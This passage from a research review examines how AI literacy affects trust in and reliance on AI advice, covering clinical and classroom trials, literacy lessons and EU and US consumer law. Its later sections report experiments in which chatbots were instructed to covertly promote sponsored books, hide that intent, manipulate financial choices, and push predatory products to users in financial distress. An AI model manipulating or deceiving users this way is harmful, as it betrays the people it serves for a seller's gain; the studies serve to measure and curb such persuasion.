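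These trials provide little evidence on whether expertise matters when people use language models. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, another 2026 study, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, first without a language model and then with one. The benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior doctors (p = 0.10). The researchers point out that the study was too small to show that the benefit was equal, and it left out junior doctors, for whom a difference would be most likely.

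### Fear of replacement

Doctors' attitudes to AI may depend on how it could affect their careers as well as on how well it works. In *Medical Students' Attitudes, Perceptions, and Self-Reported Familiarity With AI in Health Care*, Zhang, Han and colleagues combined 96 surveys covering more than 45,000 medical students in 37 countries. On average, 63% described themselves as familiar with AI or knowledgeable about it, 77% had a positive attitude toward it, and 40% were concerned that it would replace doctors. Since 77% and 40% add up to more than 100%, some students probably both like AI and fear for their profession.

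The review doesn't show whether students who knew more were less afraid, because it averages the answers to each question separately. The averages are also a poor guide to any particular medical school. The review estimates that the share worried about replacement in a new survey could be anywhere from 7% to 80%. Part of that range may come from how the questions were worded, since a student can expect AI to take over some of a radiologist's work without expecting it to replace radiologists.

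Even a clear link between knowledge and fear would be hard to interpret, because a student could learn either how often image-reading software fails or how well it performs. Fear also wouldn't necessarily affect how much people rely on AI. In the X-ray experiment, doctors' attitudes toward AI and their beliefs about professional autonomy didn't predict whether they accepted wrong advice.

### Knowing the field and knowing AI

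The evidence that domain expertise helps people use AI advice well is stronger than the evidence that AI knowledge does. Radiologists made better use of advice about X-rays than other doctors did, and the most experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead about mammograms. AI background made no clear difference among the cadets and their comparison group, and neither did self-rated AI knowledge among the doctors.

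But researchers measured medical expertise more reliably than AI knowledge. A doctor's specialty and years of practice are on record. For AI knowledge, Gaube and colleagues relied on self-reports, which predict test scores poorly, and Kahn and colleagues used an index whose only test had two questions. Poor measurement makes a real effect harder to detect. A fairer comparison would give radiologists and other doctors a proper test of AI knowledge, and show each of them enough wrong advice to tell whether they tend to follow it or did so by chance.

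General AI knowledge may also help less. Someone who knows how neural networks learn may expect an image-reading system to make mistakes, but still not know which of today's 50 images it has misread. To spot those mistakes, they need to be able to read the images themselves or know that particular system's weaknesses. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting doctors practise on selected cases that reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it with patients. This would teach a much more specific kind of AI literacy than the tests and self-ratings measure.

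AI knowledge may matter more when people cannot easily check the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule has no domain expertise, but knowing that chatbots sometimes invent sources would at least give them a reason to look up the rule. Experiments that give participants all the evidence could therefore underestimate the value of AI literacy.

None of these studies randomly assigned how much people knew, so people who know more about AI or medicine may also be more careful, more confident or better at tests. Experiments with lessons, such as *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), can address this problem for AI literacy, but researchers can't randomly assign people ten years of experience in radiology.

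### Differences between experiments and daily use

Advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an everyday tool. It was wrong in a quarter of the X-ray cases, 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and about half of the aircraft rounds with advice. This matters because people become less watchful when a system seldom fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone whose chatbot has been right 200 times in a row may therefore be less likely to catch its next mistake than a participant who has just seen three mistakes.

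A user who accepts every answer from an AI may make fewer mistakes than one who checks them all. If the system is right 99% of the time, the first user makes one mistake in 100 answers, and the second may introduce more than that by checking. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one mistake would do. Mistakes in experiments seldom have real consequences. No real aircraft were at risk in the military task, and the doctors in the X-ray study took part for a place in a prize draw.

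People at work also choose when to ask for advice. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at a case themselves, but the experiment showed the suggested diagnosis along with the X-ray. Seeing a diagnosis first may lead a doctor to look for signs that support it. Fernandes and colleagues required people to consult ChatGPT on every problem, including ones they could have solved without help. A person with good judgment about AI might show it mainly by choosing not to ask, which these experiments could not measure.

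An experiment that lasts ten minutes or an hour gives participants little time to learn from mistakes. Over several months, an accountant who uses the same program every day may discover that it handles invoices well and foreign currency badly. They may also stop checking its output as the work becomes routine. Short experiments can't show which is more common, or whether people with higher AI literacy learn a system's weaknesses faster.

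The AI systems also change over time. Fernandes and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, and many of the radiology experiments used advice that was labeled as AI advice but didn't come from AI. These results are evidence of how people respond to advice of a given quality, but not of how good today's AI advice is.

Finally, people increasingly let AI act for them instead of just asking it for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants chose which of three AI advisers they would use for various tasks, or refused all three. They refused in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. These were hypothetical choices, but they suggest that someone's willingness to take advice from AI is a poor measure of their willingness to hand over control. When an AI agent sends an email or books a flight, the user may never see a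 recommendation to accept or reject. Over-reliance then depends on which tasks people hand over and how often they check the results. Experiments that test one piece of advice at a time don't measure either of these.

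## Experiments that teach people about AI

To find out whether knowledge of AI itself affects trust and reliance, researchers have to change what people know about AI and then measure whether their trust and reliance change.

An experiment that randomizes something other than AI literacy can't establish what literacy causes. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, researchers randomly varied how socially intelligent an AI adviser seemed, but did not vary participants' AI literacy. People with higher literacy checked the AI's answers more (β = 0.33) and were less likely to suspend their own judgment (β = −0.32). The researchers warn that this isn't evidence that literacy caused the checking. Careful people may be more likely both to check answers and to read up on AI.

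Surveying the same people more than once can show whether their knowledge of AI or their trust in it changed first, but something else, such as a new job, could still have changed both. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), an overview of research on AI education and trust, describes a study that surveyed people in the United States, Spain and Chile twice. In that study, AI literacy was linked to trust in AI-generated news only indirectly, through attitudes.

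### What a good trial needs

Random assignment makes the taught and untaught groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. This is difficult in schools because researchers usually have to work with whole classes. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study of 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, which classes attended a two-hour AI workshop depended on the timetable. If those classes were already better at science, the workshop would have looked more effective than it was. Absences could have had the same effect. The researchers had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test two days later, and those who took the test may have been keener.

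The comparison group also needs an activity, preferably a different lesson of similar length. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, studied 274 American adults in December 2025. About half spent roughly 15 minutes on a game in which they played a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the responses that people would prefer. The others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among the players and by 0.37 among the viewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the video group, the results would have looked like evidence that learning how language models work makes people trust AI less. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. Because no group went without a lesson, it's also possible that people simply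 gave lower ratings the second time they answered.

Researchers should check that people learned something, preferably with a test, because self-ratings barely correlate with test scores. The test can be short. Verí describes one with 12 questions, and the median German-speaking adult answers eight correctly. But a course can teach its material without raising scores on a general test. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees improved significantly on quizzes about each unit of their course, but not on either of two AI literacy tests. The first cohort had only 13 trainees, so the tests could have missed a real improvement. The tests may also have covered things the course didn't teach.

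Finally, researchers should measure the results again weeks or months later. Just after a lesson ends, people remember it best and can most easily guess what answers the researchers hope for.

### Selective use and general suspicion

According to the calibration account, a good lesson should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. A lesson could instead make people suspicious of everything an AI system produces, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

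Research on this question began before ChatGPT. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied lessons on machine learning for people without technical training. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes two other studies. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short text about how AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

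Puppart and Aru got less encouraging results in their own experiment. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one. They then saw eight mathematics puzzles with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

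| | Longer text (19 students) | Short introduction (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |

Students who read the longer text rejected significantly more right answers (*d* = 0.78, about three-quarters of a standard deviation). They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, though this could easily be due to chance. If anything, they were worse at telling the two apart. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 14 percentage points, compared with 25 points in the other group.

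The simplest explanation is that the lesson made students equally suspicious of the AI's right and wrong answers. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because such suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance. But their sample was too small to show that over-reliance didn't fall. The published averages are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, so general suspicion remains possible.

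Puppart and Aru's exclusions may also have exaggerated the effect. They dropped five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds, but report no such rule for the short one. Across the whole sample, students who decided faster accepted more of ChatGPT's answers, both right and wrong. Removing hasty students from only one group could therefore make that group look more suspicious. But the remaining students in both groups took about equally long to decide, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

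The experiment also shows that suspicion is often not enough to find the right answer. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times, or 32%. They were choosing from four options, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The longer text included advice on writing prompts, but the students couldn't use it because they saw screenshots instead of using ChatGPT themselves.

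The French pupils attended a workshop on how language models work and fail, where they also practiced judging and improving prompts. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
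| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference was in follow-up questions. The workshop may also have made pupils more selective about prompts, but the larger drop for incomplete prompts than for complete ones could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Pupils who hadn't attended scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, but those who had attended did no worse. Practice in writing prompts may therefore have made unnecessary suspicion less harmful.

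The strongest evidence of selectivity comes from a trial on health questions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 592 Australian adults to watch an animation about ChatGPT, see the same messages as images, or see neither. All had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and none had a university education. Participants then took a five-question knowledge test and rated their trust in ChatGPT. They also rated how likely they would be to ask it various health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try").

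| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Intention to ask safer questions (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The riskier questions included whether to see a doctor about certain symptoms and what a blood test result meant. The safer ones included what a blood test measures. People who watched the animation were less willing to ask the riskier questions than people who saw neither lesson, by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The two groups were equally willing to ask the safer ones.

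This is what the calibration account predicts, but Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour, and someone who wakes at night with chest pain may not be so selective. The lessons also explained which kinds of question are risky, so participants could have given the expected answers by remembering what they had seen minutes earlier.

The American tutorial produced less selective resistance. After the lesson, an AI agent chatted with each participant and tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than viewers. If half the viewers had agreed, for example, about 37% of the players would have agreed (the data are compatible with a range of 26% to 49%). The money was imaginary, which may have made people more generous or less careful than usual.

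Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist good causes as well as bad ones. The players did show some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, they gave more to the charity than the viewers did ($72 vs. $63) and less to the agent with no stated reason ($43 vs. $61). However, these averages exclude everyone who refused, so they don't compare the original random groups.

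### Knowledge, trust and reliance can change separately

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* argues that AI literacy adjusts how much people rely on AI, rather than simply making them trust it more. Across the trials, lessons don't generally raise trust, but the evidence that people adjust their reliance in the right way is mixed.

| Trial | Knowledge | Trust or attitude | Use or reliance |
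|---|---|---|---|
| Ayre and colleagues | Higher test scores | Less trust | Less intention to ask riskier questions, no change for safer ones |
| Fan and colleagues | Higher self-ratings | Similar fall in trust in both groups | Less persuaded by AI |
| Puppart and Aru | Higher self-ratings for how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not for its limitations | Not measured | More right answers rejected, no clear change for wrong ones |
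| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Not tested | Little change | More follow-up questions, slightly better answers |

After the Australian lessons, people were still willing to ask ChatGPT the safer questions, but a researcher using only a trust scale would have concluded that the lessons had put them off it in general. In the American trial, the tutorial made players harder to persuade, which a trust scale would not have detected. Fan and colleagues found that neither trust nor self-rated literacy explained the effect. Among the French pupils, self-reported views of AI had practically no correlation with scores on the science problems (*r* = 0.01).

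Trust in a chatbot's advice can fall while general attitudes to AI improve. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop held in the United States in the summer of 2026 for 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24. Participants asked ChatGPT about problems such as social anxiety and pressure from parents, learned how chatbots can respond badly, and designed features they would prefer. Among the 12 who attended both days, average trust in chatbot advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92, while their general attitude to AI rose from 3.23 to 3.59.

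These opinions are compatible. Several participants found ChatGPT's advice too generic or thought it made wrong assumptions about their backgrounds, and then spent a day imagining how a chatbot could do better. They could have left with less trust in the advice they had seen and more hope for what AI might become. The workshop only illustrates this possibility, because it had no control group and the fall in trust was small. Five people each lowering their rating by one point would account for all of it.

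### Courses in schools and universities

Courses last longer than these brief lessons, but much of the research on them measures only whether students become more AI-literate. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis of 57 results from 16 articles on school classes, finds an average effect of 0.892 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.548 to 1.236). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pupil above about 81% of the comparison scores.

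This is a large effect on AI literacy, but the meta-analysis doesn't estimate whether pupils came to trust AI more or less, worried more about it, or became better at rejecting its wrong answers. It is also weaker evidence about pupils' knowledge if many of the studies used self-ratings rather than tests.

The researchers found no clear differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concluded that the benefits are consistent across contexts. Sixteen articles are too few to support that conclusion with much confidence, since the analysis could miss even considerable differences between courses for younger and older children.

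Before-and-after studies of single courses are weaker evidence. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that students' confidence in acknowledging AI's contribution to their work rose by 2.4 standard deviations, and their confidence in spotting invented information rose by 1.45. These effects are very large, but students were rating themselves on skills the course had just told them they were learning, and there was no comparison group of students who hadn't taken it. Greater confidence in spotting invented information could even be harmful if it makes people check less.

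*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) covers one-off workshops at three schools, where 205 pupils completed a survey beforehand and 163 afterwards. If the least interested pupils skipped the later survey, average knowledge and confidence would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

### What the lesson teaches

A lesson on AI can explain how models work, how they fail, how to use them or what harm they might do to society. Most of the trials mixed several of these topics, so it is hard to know which one produced the results. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own lessons. The American tutorial explained how companies train language models, but it also showed how AI can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade people. Players may have resisted persuasion because they saw those examples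 rather than because they understood training.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether the content of a lesson affects how people see AI. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. All three videos were under five minutes long, had the same narrator and explained how language models learn from data. The rest of each video presented the models as machines with internal mechanisms, as tools for certain tasks or as possible companions. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

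People who watched the companion video credited language models with more of these mental capacities than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos had no such effect, though they did affect people's trust and general feelings. This is some evidence against the demystification account, which predicts that explaining the mechanism makes AI seem less wondrous. It isn't decisive, because someone can be in awe of a machine without thinking it has a mind. The result also shows that lessons on the same basic facts can leave people with different beliefs, depending on how the teacher presents AI.

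Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and added a task in which participants used a language model to look up facts. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Knowing how a model works may therefore help people notice errors, at least when an answer contradicts itself. A false but consistent answer would be harder to catch.

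Lessons about AI's failures seem to work best when they're specific. Chiang and Yin's early text described one situation in which a model becomes less accurate, and the Australian animation distinguished riskier questions from safer ones, so both gave people some idea of when to be careful. The Estonian text covered many limitations, but its readers didn't feel significantly better informed about them than the other students did. They may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but not which puzzles it would get wrong. However, these trials differed in many other ways, and no trial has directly compared specific warnings with general ones on the same task.

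Even a general reminder may help if it comes at the right moment. Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 experiment in which disclaimers telling people to verify a language model's answers reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But Fan and colleagues cite research showing that labeling messages as AI-generated, which identifies their source but not their accuracy, leaves them just as persuasive.

Teaching people how to use AI could make them more enthusiastic about it. In *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning*, Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo (2026) describe an introduction to generative AI that left computer science students more comfortable with the subject and more open to it. The French workshop combined practical skills with warnings and hardly changed pupils' attitudes. The skills and the warnings may have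 had opposite effects, but only a trial that taught them separately could show this.

There is even less evidence on lessons about social harms. The Australian school workshops covered privacy, bias and faked videos alongside other topics, so their results can't isolate the effect of learning about harm. A pupil who learns that employers have used biased hiring software might become more concerned about AI in society but keep using a chatbot for homework, because nothing in the lesson suggested that the chatbot's chemistry answers were wrong.

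### How long the effects last

Almost nothing is known about whether these effects last. Researchers measured the effects of the Estonian, American and both Australian health lessons immediately afterwards, and tested the French pupils two days later. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment nine months later, but did not check what the original participants still believed.

The longest follow-up was five weeks, in a study of 126 first-year engineering students in Barcelona. Depending on their class schedules, students attended either a two-hour lecture on learning with AI or a two-hour session with practical exercises. In one exercise, students copied an AI solution to a problem and later tried to solve a similar problem alone, which showed them how little they had learned from copying.

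Immediately afterwards, the students who had done the exercises reported knowing more about good ways to use AI than those who had heard the lecture. Five weeks later, the two groups were about equal. The exercise group also reported gradually getting better at monitoring and adjusting their own use of AI, but the lecture group did not. Benazet i Montobbio and colleagues suggest that this kind of self-control takes longer to develop than knowledge.

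That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Students rated themselves, so they may have felt more in control without being so. The study had no untaught group for comparison, and five weeks of university work with AI could have changed students' habits without any special session. The study also did not test whether students accepted wrong answers from AI.

A lasting effect might not be a good one, because AI systems change. Ayre and colleagues based their lessons on what ChatGPT could do between late 2023 and May 2024, and they note that it has since gained the ability to draw on real sources in its answers. A long-term trial would therefore have to test people on the AI systems available at follow-up, as well as on what they remember.

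## What the findings mean for consumer protection

Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy want AI more. They suggested that companies may therefore benefit from aiming more of their marketing and product development at these people, and from keeping an aura of magic around AI, because explaining how it works could make it less appealing. They added that companies should not exploit these customers and should design products with their welfare in mind.

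Chiara Longoni, one of the three researchers, repeated the caveat in an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), saying that the paper describes a pattern and does not call for selling "snake oil" to people who know little about AI. She also gave milder advice, that companies should give knowledgeable customers facts about performance and show everyone else what the AI is and does. That sounds more like explaining the product than stressing its magic. Longoni said that the companies that had contacted the researchers wanted to market their products openly, but added that predatory ones would be unlikely to get in touch.

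The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that marketing AI as magical may lead customers to overestimate what it can do. In the original studies, people with low AI literacy scores did not rate AI's capabilities higher than other participants did, but they had not just seen an advertisement that called AI magical.

### Advice, companionship and emotional support

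There is little evidence that low AI literacy makes people more likely to follow a chatbot's bad advice about a debt or a symptom, give away private information, or come to depend on a chatbot that its owner can change overnight. Some of these harms do occur, and the people who understand AI least might be more exposed to them if they were also the most willing to confide in it.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who already used chatbots for emotional support. Among those with a degree, people who trusted the chatbot more used it more often. Among the 377 without one, trust made no clear difference to how often they used it after allowing for perceived benefits, such as the chatbot being available all day and not judging them. The researchers worry that people with few other sources of help may be turning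 to chatbots without first deciding whether they trust them.

That is a reasonable worry, but education isn't AI literacy, and a survey of users can't show who is most likely to become a user. The survey didn't measure harm either. Amat-Lefort and colleagues also cite a survey in which discomfort with AI was more common among people who had never heard of it (70%) than among those who had heard a lot about it (50%), the opposite of the assumption behind the marketing advice. They cite a trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice after one 20-minute session, even on serious decisions, so readiness to act on such advice is evidently not limited to a badly informed minority. The participants were no measurably better off two or three weeks later.

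According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that the chatbots reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference. The main concern in the report is for people with existing mental health problems, who may both use AI more and be more easily harmed by it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that emotional dependence may make an unsafe reply more damaging, but that conversations users chose to share can't show how common this is or whether the chatbot caused later self-harm.

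Emotional dependence on chatbots may have little to do with not knowing how they work. A user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That user knew they were talking to an AI, and someone who builds language models could feel the same way.

### Whether AI knowledge protects people from persuasion

The evidence that chatbots can steer people's choices is much stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from an online shop. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

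| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

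This is good evidence of steering but weaker evidence of harm. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the persuaded groups were about as willing to keep theirs as the other groups were. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by only about five percentage points. Steering people toward a bad loan would do more harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested higher-stakes subjects with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either read cards favouring one fund or talked to an AI model secretly instructed to promote it. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards and 62% after talking to a model instructed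 not to deceive them. The figure was only slightly higher, at 65%, when the model was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics. For health supplements, the model instructed not to deceive did no better than the cards.

Neither experiment shows whether AI literacy protects people. Salvi and colleagues suggest studying this in future research. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate their own literacy, but their main analyses compare subject areas, countries and instructions to the model rather than participants by literacy.

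The American trial of a game about training language models comes closer. Fan and colleagues recorded participants' AI expertise and education beforehand, and neither predicted who would give in to the persuasive agent. But the estimate for expertise is imprecise. Each extra point of expertise could have lowered the odds of being persuaded by as much as a third or raised them by as much as a fifth. Playing the game lowered the odds, perhaps because it included examples of how AI persuades. Knowing how a sales pitch works may protect consumers better than general knowledge of AI.

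### What European law covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. One ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Lack of knowledge isn't on the list, though it might count indirectly if a system exploited confusion that came with old age. The ban wouldn't protect a healthy, financially secure 40-year-old who believes that chatbots can't be wrong.

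A second ban, on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, protects everyone. Both bans apply only where the system distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a reader toward a sponsored novel would be unlikely to qualify. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Partly for this reason, they measured effects well short of the legal threshold.

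These bans cover what AI systems do, while companies' claims about their AI products fall mainly under an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Its usual test is the effect of a sales practice on an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that even this consumer can have cognitive biases. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the test is the effect on the average member of that group.

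The directive also protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the seller could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interprets "credulity" to cover people who, for any reason, more readily believe a particular kind of claim. So people who know little about AI could count as vulnerable under consumer law, although the AI Act's ban leaves them out.

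A company that followed the marketing advice might strengthen the case against itself. Sellers usually don't know which customers have low AI literacy, so it is hard to call these customers a clearly identifiable group. But a company that sorted its customers by AI literacy and wrote advertisements presenting AI as magical for the bottom third would have identified the group itself, and would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen the effect. The directive does allow obvious exaggeration. Calling a photo app "magical" is probably harmless, but saying that a companion app truly understands your feelings is closer to a factual claim, and some buyers would believe it.

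The AI Act's disclosure rules do not fully protect the people who know least about AI. Since August 2026, companies that provide chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. In those cases, a company can leave out the notice even if users who know less would not realize they are dealing with AI.

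### American action against deceptive claims

The main federal consumer protection law in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and does not list vulnerable groups. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Here too, the standard would change if a seller targeted people who know little about AI.

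In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases involving AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The agency continued to bring such cases after the change of administration. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, a test had found it to be 53% accurate.

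But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That complaint was about what customers might do with the tool, not about false claims to buyers. The reversal left in place the rule against false claims about AI products, though how much the rule protects anyone depends on which cases the agency brings. The rule also does little to address awe, because an advertisement can make a product seem enchanting without making a claim that a court could check.

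### Labels, warnings and AI literacy

Much of consumer protection law assumes that people can look after themselves once they have the relevant facts. The bookshop experiment casts some doubt on this, because labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The result doesn't prove that labels are useless, since the data are compatible with a fall of about 12 points, a third of what persuasion had added, and the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

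A different warning worked better in Orchinik and Rand's (2026) *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half, though this was only about two points on a 100-point scale. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by making people suspicious of AI in general.

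The two warnings differed in what they explained. Orchinik and Rand described a tactic, one-sided argument, that people could then look out for. The bookshop's labels marked the sponsored books but not the tactics most closely associated with successful persuasion, which were casting doubt on the other books and describing them flatly. The subject may also matter, since people have reasons to defend their political views but may not much mind which novel they end up with.

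Only a few experiments examine whether AI labels affect some people differently from others. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) showed 261 people in Japan texts such as apology letters and news reports, then told them how much of each text AI had supposedly written or edited. Readers generally thought less of the author afterwards, but those who rated their own AI literacy higher were more forgiving. If that holds for products, labels would make less literate buyers more wary.

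It would be a mistake to lean on this result, since people who like AI may both rate themselves highly and forgive its use.

*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and detailed labels among 60 Chinese high-school students. Light internet users benefited most from simple labels, while heavy users gained more trust and technical understanding from detailed ones. This suggests matching labels to readers, but each version had only about 20 students, and internet use is a poor measure of AI literacy. None of these four experiments gave people a proper test of AI knowledge and then compared how high and low scorers responded to a label. Repeating the bookshop experiment with such a test would be an obvious next step.

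### Informed buyers or safer products

The best argument for relying on informed buyers is that a little knowledge can be very effective. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chatbots instructed to recommend sponsored products. Adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's message made the open-source models recommend those products 47 times less often and stopped the OpenAI models from recommending them at all. Someone who knows to add this request doesn't need a regulator to ban sponsored recommendations, and people who find such recommendations useful can keep them.

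*Just Ask for a Table* also gives a reason not to rely on buyers to protect themselves. The trick works only for people who know it, and the paper concludes that it doesn't help users in financial distress, who are in no position to compare offers. When such a user asked for help, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a predatory product in all 200 trials, and ten open-source models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The two OpenAI models are old, and the experiment involved no real borrowers. But a company that deploys a chatbot can prevent it from promoting these products to any user, whereas teaching every borrower the trick would take years and have to start again whenever sellers changed their methods.

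Hidden persuasion is harder still for buyers to deal with. When the bookshop's chatbot was told to hide its intent, only 15% of participants reported noticing any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, requiring outside audits of the instructions companies give their models, or limiting the tactics that shopping agents may use. Such rules have drawbacks, and a badly written one could stop a chatbot from giving a frank opinion that a customer wants. Still, the case for putting the main duty on sellers is stronger where buyers can't see the influence or where one mistake could do them serious harm. A warning that explains the tactic may be enough when the influence is visible and the stakes are low.

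The disputed link between low AI literacy and enthusiasm is too weak to help regulators or marketers much. In the studies of individuals by Tully and colleagues that found an overall negative link, the correlations ran from −0.07 to −0.32. If both measures follow bell curves, between 52% and 60% of people with below-average literacy would be more receptive than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A regulator or marketer who assumed that a person with below-average literacy was more receptive than average would therefore be wrong 40% to 48% of the time. For some tasks, such as analysing medical test results, people with higher literacy were keener.

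To show that an advertisement exploited people who know little about AI, a regulator would need evidence that they misunderstood the advertisement and that this affected what they bought. Even a strong link between low AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI would not be enough, because wanting a product more than other people do isn't evidence of having been misled about it.

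## What the findings mean for AI literacy policy

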